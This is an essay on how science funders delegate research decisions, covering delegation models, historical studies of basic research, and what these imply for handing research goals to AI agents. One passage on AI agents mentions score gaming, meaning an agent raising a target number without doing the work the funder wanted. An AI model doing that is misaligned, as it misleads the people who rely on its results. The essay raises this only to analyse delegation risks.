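# How science funders delegate research, and what their experience suggests for handing research goals to AI

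## How funders delegate research, and what is now delegated to AI

Research funding is the money that governments, charities and companies pay for scientific work, and the payer seldom does the work itself. A health ministry that wants better treatments for tuberculosis does not know which experiments will lead to them. It hands some of the decisions to people who know more: what to study, which project deserves the money, when to change course. Whoever receives such a decision, a person or lately an AI system, is a delegate. (Economists say "agent", which now invites confusion with AI agents.)

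Funders differ in which decisions they keep. In investigator-initiated funding the researcher chooses the question, while in mission-directed funding the funder names the problem or the result it wants. During the Second World War, the US government bought medical research through contracts, which gave it control over the direction and goals of the work. At the end of 1945, its medical research agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), converted those contracts into grants, under which scientists pick the problem. Ginexi recounts this history in *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?*, drawing on 22 years as an NIH program officer, an official who manages the grants in a field. The NIH is now the world's largest single funder of biomedical research and still uses both kinds of funding.

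### One question, four arrangements

A few bacteria often survive antibiotic treatment even though they carry no resistance gene, and the infection can come back. Microbiologists call these cells persisters. Suppose a microbiologist wants to find out how they survive.

In an open grant call, she picks that question herself. The NIH invites such proposals through "parent announcements", which cover any project within an institute's mission. Her proposal goes to peer review, in which a panel of outside scientists, called a study section, scores the significance of the question, the rigor of the approach and her qualifications. An advisory council then considers whether the work fits the institute's mission, and the institute's director makes the final decision. Her proposal only has to look better than the others, even if nobody at the NIH had wanted an answer about persisters. If her first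 hypothesis fails after a year, she decides what to try next.

A targeted call starts with the funder. A program officer notices that the institute pays for a great deal of work on resistance genes and almost none on persisters. He writes up a concept and defends it at a public meeting of the advisory council, which then votes. According to Ginexi, some ideas went before a council twice and still failed. If this one passes, the institute publishes a Request for Applications, which sets out the topic, the budget and the review criteria. Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, reports that the calls he studied each set aside roughly $2–3 million. A specially convened panel can then score the persister proposals against one another, so they don't have to compete with proposals on cancer and heart disease. The microbiologist still chooses her approach and whether to apply. A colleague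 who has spent ten years on resistance genes faces a harder choice between continuing that work and shifting it toward the topic being funded.

A funder that supports a person over the long term may never consider the question about persisters. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US charity, supports biomedical scientists this way for renewable terms of several years. A committee looks at what the microbiologist has done and what sort of scientist she seems to be. Once appointed, she can work on persisters, drop them in the second year for something she finds more interesting, and account for all her work when the term ends.

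In the last arrangement, one official makes most of the decisions. This program manager designs a research program, picks its projects and may redirect or end them. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, made the model famous. In the microbiologist's field, the manager might set a goal of finding a drug that halves relapse in infected mice within four years. He picks three teams pursuing different mechanisms, perhaps including one that outside reviewers disliked, and writes milestones into their contracts. The microbiologist leads one of the teams. If she misses her milestone at eighteen months, the manager can stop her project and move the money to another team, even if her results are interesting.

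| | Open call | Targeted call | Support of a person | Program manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | Researcher | Funder sets the topic, researcher the approach | Researcher | Manager |
| Who selects | Outside panel scores, director decides | Special panel scores, director decides | Committee | Manager, often with advice |
| Who changes course midway | Researcher, within the project | Researcher, within the topic | Researcher, freely | Manager |
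| What the funder looks at afterwards | Papers, and the next proposal | Papers, and their fit to the topic | The body of work, at renewal | Milestones |

In practice, funders mix these arrangements, and the label on an arrangement can mislead. The NIH procedure above held until early 2025. Ginexi, who opposes the changes made since then, writes that the health department must now approve an idea for a targeted call before the advisory council sees it, and that each institute may put forward only five. She counts 83% fewer posted funding opportunities in 2025 than in recent years. The agency wants researchers to apply through parent announcements instead, which nominally shifts funding toward investigator-initiated research. But a new policy also requires every award to align with the administration's priorities. If officials apply it strictly, they will still steer research, but by choosing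 winners rather than by writing targeted calls.

### Productivity and steerability

Productivity and steerability both matter when a funder compares such arrangements. Productivity is valued output per unit of money, time or compute (computer processing). Steerability is how far researchers or AI systems change what they work on when the funder asks for something different, and how much money, time or compute that change takes.

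A funding arrangement can produce many papers per dollar and still be hard to steer, or the reverse. In an invented example, a charity pays ten microbiology laboratories the same sum each year. Under a hands-off arrangement, each laboratory publishes four good papers a year, 40 in all. When the charity announces that it would like more work on persisters, one laboratory switches to that topic. Under a second arrangement, an official picks the projects, and eight laboratories switch after the same announcement. But they have to learn new methods and write reports for the official, so output across the ten falls to two papers each, or 20 in all. The hands-off arrangement yields twice as many papers per dollar, while the managed one is much easier to steer.

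If the charity values only papers on persisters, the comparison reverses, because it gets four from the first arrangement and sixteen from the second. A claim about productivity therefore means little until we know which output was counted. Steerability also depends on cost. If the charity had needed to double its grants to get the eight laboratories to move, the same change of direction would have cost far more, and the arrangement would be less steerable than it looked. Steerability is not good in itself, because if the charity is wrong about persisters, the nine laboratories that ignored it have saved it from an expensive mistake.

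### Why winners and losers are hard to compare

Comparing researchers who got the money with researchers who did not can't show on its own what a funding arrangement achieves, because funders try to pick the better researchers. Suppose the winners of a grant publish twelve papers over the following years and the losers publish seven. If the winners would have published ten without the grant, the grant produced two of the five extra papers, and the other three reflect differences that already existed between the groups. Nobody can observe how many papers the winners would have published without the grant.

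Economists get around this in several ways. One is regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff. Suppose a panel ranks 200 proposals and the money runs out after the fiftieth. The proposals ranked 49th and 52nd are probably about equally good, and a slightly different panel might have swapped them. Later output will tend to decline smoothly down the ranking, so the size of any sudden drop just after fiftieth place is a fair estimate of the award's effect. This estimate applies to applicants near the cutoff and is little guide to the effect on those at the top of the ranking. It is unreliable if officials can move favored applicants above the cutoff. If rejected applicants find money elsewhere, it measures the advantage of this grant over the next-best source, which is smaller than the effect of having any money.

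A committee that hand-picks people may not leave a ranked list of candidates. Researchers then match each funded scientist with an unfunded one in the same field, at the same career stage, and with a similar record before the award. This accounts only for recorded differences. If the committee learned in an interview that a candidate had a superb idea, her match probably lacks one as good, and researchers would attribute the idea's effect to the award. Matched results therefore deserve more doubt, but they are often the best evidence available on long-term support of people.

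Myers used a method related to the cutoff method to study targeted calls at the NIH. He compared scientists whose proposals were of equal quality but whose chances of winning differed because of budget constraints unrelated to them. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, so he could observe both the rate and the direction of research in the same people. Both effects faded after four to five years.

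An experimenter can avoid much of this difficulty with AI systems by giving the same model the same problem twice, under different instructions. But most of what AI companies publish about their own use of AI does not come from such experiments. Staff choose which work to hand over, and presumably choose work they expect to succeed, so this evidence has the same selection problem.

### What laboratories hand to research agents

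A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many research steps without a human directing each one. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) distinguishes research agents from assistants, which work under close human direction, and from self-driving laboratories, which choose and run physical experiments within a fixed domain. For a funder, it is more useful to distinguish these systems by how much of the problem a human has to specify.

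The least a person can delegate is a task. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, gives the example of fixing an export button. A problem with a score leaves more for the agent to decide. The human chooses a number to raise and the agent looks for a way to raise it, as when Anthropic set Claude to close the gap to a perfect score on tests of model behavior. An open question, such as why a network slows down under heavy load, may come with no number, so the agent must also judge when it has found the answer. The most a person can delegate is the choice of question, such as what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain between Claude and people in choosing goals. These categories also overlap in practice. In an April 2026 study, Claude agents designed every experiment on an open problem in AI safety,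 but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring.

The companies' accounts of their daily work fit this picture, though they are reporting on themselves. In *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on September 6, OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

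OpenAI also sorted the output of its coding agents into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and high-level planning made up a minimal share. This measure understates planning, because a decision to drop a project takes a sentence while the code for a project takes thousands of lines. How often people intervened is more informative. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours.

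On September 17, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic compiled this figure, its best-known, itself from Slack messages and other internal records. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale that defines "leads", which the research group Epoch AI devised. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Only at AL5 would the AI identify the problem and decide what work the problem needs, and Anthropic placed none of the work it measured at that level. So a person may well have chosen the question in every case behind the 26%.

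Even so, the volume of delegated work is large. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's count of about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A later Anthropic study, summarized in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. This suggests that human attention is scarce. It does not prove that agents fail without direction, because little is lost when a session waits if one person keeps several open.

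An outside check by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, followed on November 5. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal research, looking at data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports its main findings that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 and that most of the speed-up was due to AI. Humans remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish interprets METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

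Outsiders can verify only some of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The companies expect the boundary to move. On November 10 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met a threshold in its safety policy concerning AI-assisted research doubling the pace of capability gains. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier it had judged, with stated uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on November 30 that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be capable of it "in the near future". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*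 quotes this passage with some scorn for a company whose claims nobody outside can audit.

In late 2026, laboratories routinely give AI tasks and problems whose solutions can be scored. They also give it open questions under supervision, but people still choose the questions. A researcher who writes a high-level prompt, watches the work and steps in when it drifts is closer to a program manager than to a panel reviewing proposals in an open call, and few AI researchers are trained for that job. Funders have used this approach and its alternatives with human scientists for eighty years. It is unclear how much of what they have learned about getting good work from scientists, and about changing what scientists work on, applies to AI, which has no laboratory to re-equip and no career to protect.

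## Why a funder would let the researcher choose the question

A charity that lets a microbiologist decide whether to study persisters gives up a decision it could have made itself. Defenders of that choice argue that she knows the field better than the charity does, that nobody can predict which research will turn out to be useful, or that scientists have a right to choose their own questions. The first two arguments are about results. If they are sound, they could also justify letting an AI system choose the question, provided it resembles a scientist in the ways those arguments depend on. The third argument is about the rights of persons, so it needs a justification other than results.

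### Local knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle that many helpers must finish as fast as possible. If each helper takes an equal share of the pieces, few pieces in any share will fit together. Giving every helper a full duplicate set is hardly better. The fast method is to let everybody work on one puzzle in sight of the others, so that whenever one person fits a piece, the rest can look for the next step it makes possible. A supervisor who decided where each piece went would slow the whole group to his own speed.

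Polanyi's argument about science runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows the final result in advance, so science can only advance step by step.
2. Progress is fastest if the person most competent to judge a step decides on it.
3. Competence is local, because no scientist soundly understands more than a tiny fraction of science.
4. Scientists see one another's published results and adjust their plans to them.
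5. Each scientist works on the problem where he can contribute most.
6. Therefore independent scientists who adjust to one another make the fastest progress possible, and central direction would bring it virtually to a standstill.

The fifth premise needs support, since a scientist might prefer an easy or fashionable problem. Polanyi relied on professional standards. Scientists can judge work in neighboring fields, their neighbors can judge the fields beyond, and these overlapping judgments form a common opinion about what is plausible, valuable and original. He thought appointments and grants should follow that opinion. So Polanyi's scientist is independent of the funder but not of her colleagues, much like an applicant to an open grant call whose proposal is reviewed by a study section.

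Polanyi's main evidence is an episode he took part in. In 1945 the committee that distributed state money to British universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped to draw up the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. A year later the Society recommended seven new schools of research, with little effect on the universities. Polanyi preferred Manchester's practice of hiring the most eminent physicist it could attract. Each of four successive appointments had brought in a branch of physics that was rare at the time.

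This is one case, told by an opponent of the plan, and the Society had no money to offer with its list. The episode suggests that even experts find it hard to name neglected fields, but it is poor evidence for Polanyi's stronger claim about science, that "you cannot shape it". Industrial and government laboratories routinely research assigned problems, and Polanyi left them out of his argument. Myers's study of targeted calls at the NIH also counts against the claim, since the winners' papers moved closer to the topic.

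The jigsaw comparison also assumes that researchers and their funder want the same result. A health ministry that wants a treatment for tuberculosis wants that problem solved first, but the most competent researcher may find another problem more interesting.

### How much freedom superior knowledge justifies

Economists have a standard model for this conflict. In the late 1970s, Bengt Holmström asked which decisions a boss should leave to a better-informed subordinate. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel asked how much the boss can learn from a subordinate's advice when the two want different things.

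Suppose the charity will pay for one project on persisters. The possible projects lie along a line, with bedside trials near 0, basic cell chemistry near 1, and more theoretical work beyond that. The project that would serve the charity best is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the microbiologist can tell where it is. Even if both knew the same facts, she would choose a project a distance *b* farther along the line, toward basic research, than the charity would. This distance is the preference gap. The charity's loss is the square of the distance between the project it gets and the one that would serve it best, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. The charity can't pay her to give up her preference.

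Suppose the gap *b* is 0.2. If the charity specifies the project blindly, its best choice is the middle of the line, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

The charity could instead ask for advice and keep the decision, but then the researcher would have a reason to exaggerate. If the charity funded whatever point she reported, she would report one 0.2 too high. If it subtracted 0.2 to correct for that, she would add another 0.2. Crawford and Sobel showed that only coarse advice is credible in this situation. Here she can credibly report only whether the best project lies below or above 0.1. The charity funds a project at 0.05 if she says "below" and one at 0.55 if she says "above". When the best project is at exactly 0.1, she would like one at 0.3, which is equally far from both, so she has no reason to lie when the best project is below or above 0.1. The average loss is (0.1³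 + 0.9³)/12, or 0.061.

With full freedom, she picks a project that is 0.2 too basic every time, and the loss is 0.2², or 0.040. The charity always gets a project fairly close to the one it most wants, though never exactly that one.

Freedom up to a limit works better still. Suppose the charity will pay for any project up to 0.8 but nothing more basic. When the best project lies below 0.6, the limit makes no difference and the loss stays at 0.040. When it lies above 0.6, the researcher takes the project at 0.8, which the charity would also have picked if it knew only that the best project lay between 0.6 and 1. The average loss falls to 0.029. For any gap *b* up to one half, the best limit is 1 − *b*.

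| Average loss to the funder | *b* = 0.2 | *b* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Funder specifies blindly | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Delegate advises, funder decides | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Full freedom | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Freedom up to 1 − *b* | 0.029 | 0.075 |

At a gap of 0.4, the charity ignores her advice and picks the middle, because once the gap reaches 0.25 she would not honestly report which side of a dividing line the charity's best choice falls on, wherever the line is drawn. Giving her full freedom at 0.4 leads to nearly twice the loss of choosing blindly. The limit, now at 0.6, still gives the lowest loss, but it is only a tenth lower than the loss from choosing blindly. At a gap of 0.5, the limit does not reduce the loss at all.

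The researcher's superior knowledge therefore justifies full freedom only if it outweighs the preference gap, which in this example means a gap below 0.29. Full freedom also beats advice whenever the gap is small enough for advice to be informative. But a well-chosen limit beats full freedom whenever there is any gap. This supports a targeted call that names persisters and leaves the approach open more than it supports letting the microbiologist study whatever she likes.

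In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) showed more generally that delegating works better than asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the funder's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the funder worse off unless the conflict is extreme, and that it is sometimes best to hand the decision to an intermediary. This might be a program manager whose tastes lie between the charity's and the microbiologist's.

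Dessein's comparison depends on decisions that can fall anywhere along a line, but many funding decisions are yes or no. In *Accept or reject*, which models yes-or-no decisions, an uninformed funder gets the same outcome whether the delegate decides or only recommends. Either way, a more biased delegate gets more bad projects accepted.

In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished between formal and real authority. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision, which tends to go to whoever has the information. An institute director who approves a panel's ranking without reading the proposals has formal authority, but the panel has most of the real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the delegate has to work to become informed, and she has less reason to do so if her boss may overrule her. A funder that gives up the right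 to decide loses control but may get a better-informed delegate.

### An AI in the delegate's place

The model's assumption that the delegate knows more holds for an AI system in some respects. It can read far more published results than any scientist, and Polanyi's scientists adjust their work to those results. After running two hundred experiments overnight, it also has findings that its supervisor has not read. But Polanyi thought that nobody can fully write down the methods of science, and that apprentices learn them from a master as they would an art. Someone who has grown persisters for years may see at a glance that a culture has gone wrong, while an AI trained on text has that knowledge only if somebody wrote it down.

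The AI companies' own accounts suggest that the advantage depends on which decision a person hands over. Claude agents have designed every experiment on a problem that people chose, but Anthropic reports large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals. Local knowledge is therefore a stronger reason to let an AI choose the next experiment than to let it choose the question.

Poor judgment can harm a funder's interests as much as a preference gap. Suppose a research agent aims at exactly what the charity wants but typically misjudges the best project by 0.3. If it treats its estimate as certain, the loss is 0.09, slightly worse than choosing blindly. If it allows for its unreliability and stays nearer the middle of the line, the loss falls by about half. A funder would need to know how well the agent's confidence matches its accuracy before giving it much freedom.

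Less is known about the preference gap. A scientist's gap comes from her equipment, reputation, taste and career hopes. An AI has no career, and it will work on persisters if told to. But its choices among persister projects may still be skewed by what its training rewarded, or by instructions that left out something the charity cares about. If the charity has given it a number to raise, the gap may take the form of gaming the score, which means raising the number without doing the work the charity wanted. None of the company accounts described earlier gives a figure for such a gap.

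A funder also loses more when it doesn't know the size of the gap. Suppose the charity thinks the agent is equally likely to have no gap or a gap of 0.4. The average gap is 0.2, as in the first example, but large misses count disproportionately. The expected loss under full freedom is therefore 0.080, twice the loss with a known gap of 0.2 and barely less than the loss from choosing blindly. The best single limit drops from 0.8 to about 0.72, and the loss under it rises from 0.029 to 0.044. If the charity could find out which kind of agent it had, it would give full freedom to one without a gap and limit the other to 0.6, for an average loss of 0.037. A funder that is unsure of the gap should set tighter limits than it would for a known gap of the same average size, and should be willing to pay for tests. If it doesn't know the gap's direction, it needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

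Some tests are easier to run on an AI than on a scientist. The charity can judge the microbiologist only by the choices she has made in one career, but it can give an AI thousands of past funding decisions and see what it tends to choose. The outcomes may have been in the AI's training data, though, and the next version of the model may choose differently.

People still hold the formal authority over AI research, but their real authority depends on what they manage to check. A supervisor who skims and approves forty plans a day has little. Aghion and Tirole's point about initiative probably matters less for AI. A scientist may try harder if she knows that nobody will overrule her, but how long an AI system searches before settling on a plan depends largely on its instructions and compute budget. A funder can change both to get a longer search while keeping the right to decide.

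### Unpredictability and the evidence from past discoveries

In July 1945, Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed the US government's wartime research, sent the president *Science—the Endless Frontier*, a plan for supporting science in peacetime. Bush (1945) argued that new products and processes draw on a stock of basic knowledge, which he called "scientific capital". Some basic research is sure to prove useful, but nobody can predict which projects will, so the government can't fund only the useful ones. He concluded that it should pay for basic research and let scientists follow their curiosity, because progress comes from "the free play of free intellects".

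Polanyi gave an example from January 1945, when someone on a BBC program asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, forty years after its publication. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Einstein could not have had the bomb in mind when he published the theory, because a dozen or more major discoveries still had to be made first.

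One example can't show how often this happens. Researchers have tried to find out by tracing finished technologies back to the work behind them, but three well-known American studies reached conflicting conclusions.

The Defense Department went first, with *Project Hindsight* (1969) from its Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. Teams of specialists examined twenty weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile and a navigation satellite, for science and technology that earlier equipment had lacked. They documented 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it. In 61% of cases, the work aimed at a specific military requirement. A widely quoted breakdown attributes only two of the events to undirected basic science.

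But the teams counted only contributions made after the Second World War, and they finished collecting data in 1967, so the study covered roughly twenty years. By their own estimate, basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took twenty or more. The study therefore missed much of the research that Bush had in mind. The department acknowledged in the preface that the study had not examined the role of basic science. The project's director added that people who knew no wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor.

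The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the research that had come out so badly, sponsored a reply, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). A research institute in Chicago traced five innovations as far back as it needed to: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a technique that uses solidified gases. It concluded that all five originated in research without a practical mission, which made up about 70% of the events it traced. The choice of innovations probably favored this result, since the electron microscope and matrix isolation are themselves research tools.

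The dates in TRACES suggest that the window explains only part of the disagreement. Twenty years before the innovation, 70% of the research events without a mission had already happened, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. A twenty-year window would therefore have removed most of the first group and kept most of the second. Research without a mission would still have made up at least two-fifths of the remaining events, far more than two in 710. The rest of the disagreement must come from other differences between the studies. One looked at military equipment and the other mostly at civilian technology, and they classified events by different rules. In TRACES, each team decided for itself what counted as research without a mission.

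The third study came from medicine. Comroe and Dripps (1974) complained that Hindsight had strengthened the Johnson administration's position on basic research. In 1976 they published a study that traced ten advances in heart and lung medicine to 529 key articles, and they set no limit on how far back they looked. They classed 62% of the articles as basic research and 41% as not clinically oriented at the time, so at least a fifth were both basic and clinically oriented. Much of this "basic" research was aimed at a medical problem, and a funder that named the problem might also have paid for it.

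The 62% figure has not held up well either. *Comroe and Dripps revisited* (Smith, 1987) called the study unscientific and asked for better ones. In *From bedside to bench*, Grant, Green and Mason (2010) tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborns and concluded that the method as reported was not repeatable, reliable or valid. Using a method based on publication databases and a time lag of about 17 years, they classified only 2–21% of the research behind five advances as basic. But they classified each article by its journal. Grant later called this measure "too crude" in an email published by the advocacy group Speaking of Research in its defense of Comroe and Dripps, *In defense of "The Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science"* (2010).

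All these studies start from successes and work backward. They leave out the freely chosen projects that led nowhere, and they can't show what directed research would have produced for the same money. I would not use their percentages to divide a budget. They do support the narrower claims that useful technology often depends on research done decades earlier by people who did not have that technology in mind, and that a funder who looks back only twenty years will underestimate how often this happens.

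### Whether free research produces more surprises

Even with a reliable count, Bush's argument would be incomplete. If nobody can predict which basic research will prove useful, scientists can't either, and a funder could just as well choose questions at random. To justify letting scientists choose, Bush must also assume that their curiosity leads to more fruitful knowledge than the funder's practical aims do.

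Bedessem and Ruphy (2016), in *Serendipity*, examined a version of that premise. They distinguished unforeseen uses of knowledge, such as relativity's role in the atomic bomb, from surprising results that open a new line of research. The cancer drug cisplatin began with a surprise of the second kind. Scientists studying how electric fields affect bacteria noticed that the cells had stopped dividing. Platinum from the electrode had formed a new compound that stopped the division. Defenders of free science often cite such cases, but Bedessem and Ruphy replied that surprises of this kind should be more common in applied research.

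Their first reason is experimental control. A physicist testing a fundamental theory isolates the phenomenon from other causes, so unknown causes are less likely to appear. Applied researchers often have to intervene in a system they only partly understand. For example, drug developers found that tumors contained large amounts of a protein that makes blood vessels grow, and they designed drugs to block it. In clinical tests, one of these drugs, Avastin, sometimes stimulated tumor growth, and researchers then began to study the protein's wider effects.

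The other reason is that scientists are reluctant to abandon a theory that explains a great deal, so they tend to absorb awkward results into it. When cancer researchers who traced the disease to small, local mutations also found large-scale disorganization of the genome, they kept the theory and added the assumption that cancer cells are genetically unstable. Radiotherapists in the early twentieth century had no general theory of cancer to protect. They tried many doses, distances and schedules and built a separate explanation for each.

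Bedessem and Ruphy chose their cases to illustrate the argument and did not count surprises in either kind of research. A strong theory can also make surprises easier to notice. Astronomers noticed a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit only because Newton's theory predicted the orbit so precisely, and explaining the discrepancy took general relativity. So the claim that applied research produces more surprises is unproven, but the opposite assumption, on which the usual defense of free science depends, is no better supported.

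Their distinction between choosing the aim of research and being free to change course is more useful for a funder. A funder can name a practical problem and let scientists abandon any approach that stops looking promising. Or it can let scientists choose their own aim but hold them to a plan for every step. Scientists need freedom to change course if they are to follow up a surprise, and an open call with a rigid work plan does not give them that freedom. A later version, *Scientific autonomy and the unpredictability of scientific inquiry* (2019), urged policymakers to worry less about who sets the agenda and more about keeping research flexible.

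This argument is about results and applies readily to AI. A person can choose the problem and let a research agent change its approach whenever an experiment gives a strange result. The agent must then notice that the result is strange and treat it as interesting. An agent told to raise a score has little reason to do this, because an anomaly that does not raise the score looks like a distraction.

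The argument fits AI less well on variety. Because research is unpredictable, it makes sense to have many people make different bets. Ten thousand scientists differ in training and taste and make different mistakes, while copies of one model may all favor the same approaches and overlook the same anomalies, even if each is free to choose. Project Hindsight's investigators found a related pattern when they sampled important scientific contributions by people outside the circle of recognized experts. In each case, the scientist had disagreed with his peers about the approach, moved away and found new funding. The investigators recommended keeping several sources of money for every field. If researchers and reviewers all rely on the same few models, a second funder may give the same answer as the first. Using different models or instructions might restore some variety, but a funder would have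 to arrange it.

### Rights, and the public's claim on the agenda

The right to free inquiry does not depend on results. People are entitled to think for themselves, and trying to find out whether something is true is part of thinking. A government that forbids a question therefore wrongs the people who want to pursue it, even if their research would have failed. Germany's constitution protects freedom in research, art and teaching.

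As it stands, this right protects a researcher from interference but doesn't entitle her to money, just as freedom of speech doesn't entitle a novelist to an advance. If the charity turns the microbiologist down, she is still free to study persisters with someone else's money. A defender of the right could answer that she needs a laboratory, so whoever controls the money controls which questions she can ask. I think this is a good reason to have many funders and to insist that public ones treat applicants fairly, but a weak reason for any one charity to pay for a question that doesn't interest it. Polanyi also denied that he was asking society to pay for scientists' private pleasure.

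Polanyi held that state control of science leads to the collapse of freedom in the whole society, according to Hartl's *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science* (2012). Hartl takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously, but thinks his main conclusions should be more moderate. The danger from state control is easier to see where a government controls all research money than where one ministry issues a call for proposals on tuberculosis.

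Ruphy (2014), in *Quelles formes de limitation de l'autonomie de la science sont (épistémologiquement) acceptables*, lists the related defense that scientists can give neutral expert advice only if they are independent. A ministry that can end a toxicologist's career should not expect a frank report on a pesticide the ministry has approved. This argument concerns the quality of advice, so it could in principle apply to an AI. But the company that trains a research agent can alter its behavior far more thoroughly than a ministry can influence a professor, so letting the agent choose its own questions would not make its advice independent of the company.

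In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that scientists don't have the last word on what is worth studying, because which truths matter depends partly on human interests, and scientists have no special authority over those. In his ideal, which he called well-ordered science, a society's research agenda matches the one that representatives of all its members would choose through a hypothetical process. The representatives would start with whatever preferences they have, then revise them after learning about one another's needs and hearing from scientists what research might achieve and how some questions bear on others. Experts would estimate how likely each line of research is to succeed. The representatives would look for an agenda that all of them can accept, and vote if they couldn't find one.

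Kitcher warned against letting uninformed preferences decide, and he did not propose a popular vote on grant proposals. His standard is hard to apply because nobody can observe the result of a deliberation that never took place, so an official can always claim that an informed public would have agreed with him. Small assemblies of citizens who hear from experts could give some indication, though a few dozen people meeting over a few weekends are a poor substitute for deliberation by the whole public.

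Kitcher's standard also conflicts less with Polanyi and Bush than it seems to. Informed representatives would hear the arguments about local knowledge and unpredictability and, if convinced, might reserve part of the budget for questions that scientists choose. That freedom would then have the public's backing. Kitcher's standard does change how a funder should read the delegation model, which measures every loss from the funder's point of view. Suppose an informed public would want research 0.2 closer to the basic end than the charity does. A microbiologist with a gap of 0.2 and full freedom then picks exactly what the public would want, and the charity's limit makes the choice worse by the public's standard.

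Kitcher's standard applies to research by people or AI systems, but the argument from rights covers only people. A research agent that drops a topic on instruction has lost no right, unless such systems have interests of their own, which philosophers dispute. A funder that keeps the choice of question from an AI therefore needs to consider only the results and what the public could claim. The scientists who work alongside the AI still have their rights. If a laboratory ends a researcher's own project and gives her budget to agents working on a question management chose, she loses some freedom of inquiry, even though nobody has forbidden her anything.

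## What targeted calls cost and what they achieve

A funder that names a topic still depends on researchers to apply. If the charity offers money for work on persisters and only people who already study persisters apply, it may be paying for research that would have happened anyway. To attract others, it has to make changing topics worthwhile for them. A researcher's switching cost is what it takes to get her to move to a different topic.

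### The price of a change of topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much more money it takes to attract scientists whose work is farther from the topic of a targeted call. It studied scientists who could have answered targeted calls from the NIH, most of whom didn't, and compared how often they entered depending on the money offered and how close their work was to the topic.

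He first needed a measure of distance. The National Library of Medicine, which runs the main database of biomedical articles, has an algorithm that estimates how likely a reader of one document is to be interested in another. It gives every topic in a document a weight, which rises with the number of times the topic occurs there and falls with how common the topic is in the whole literature. It then multiplies each topic's weight in one document by its weight in the other and adds up the products:

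similarity(a, b) = Σ w(a) × w(b), where w = λ / √f

Here *f* is the topic's frequency in the literature, and λ depends on how often the document mentions the topic. Suppose a call and a paper each mention bacteria and persister cells equally often. If bacteria appear in one document in 100 and persister cells in one in 10,000, the shared mention of persister cells adds a hundred times as much to the score as the shared mention of bacteria. Myers used this score to compare the text of each call with each scientist's earlier papers.

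Myers studied about 20 million pairs, each matching one scientist with one call. The scientist entered in only 5.5 of every 10,000 pairs. A call that offers more money attracts more competitors, which discourages each scientist from entering and hides part of the money's effect. Myers therefore predicted every scientist's chance of entering, and used the sum of the other scientists' chances as the competition each scientist would expect. With expected competition held fixed, one standard deviation more money added four to five entries per 10,000 pairs. One standard deviation more similarity between a scientist's papers and the call added 15 to 24, depending on which papers he compared and how he combined the scores.

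The response to similarity is also much stronger among the closest matches. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A call for research on persisters would therefore draw mostly on the few laboratories already doing very similar work.

Myers estimated that a project at the average distance from a scientist's earlier work must offer four times as much expected grant money to attract her as much as one that is a standard deviation closer. He gave the example of a team that had tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. For that team, the closer project is a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species, and the average one is a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, though most outsiders would see the two as the same kind of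 work.

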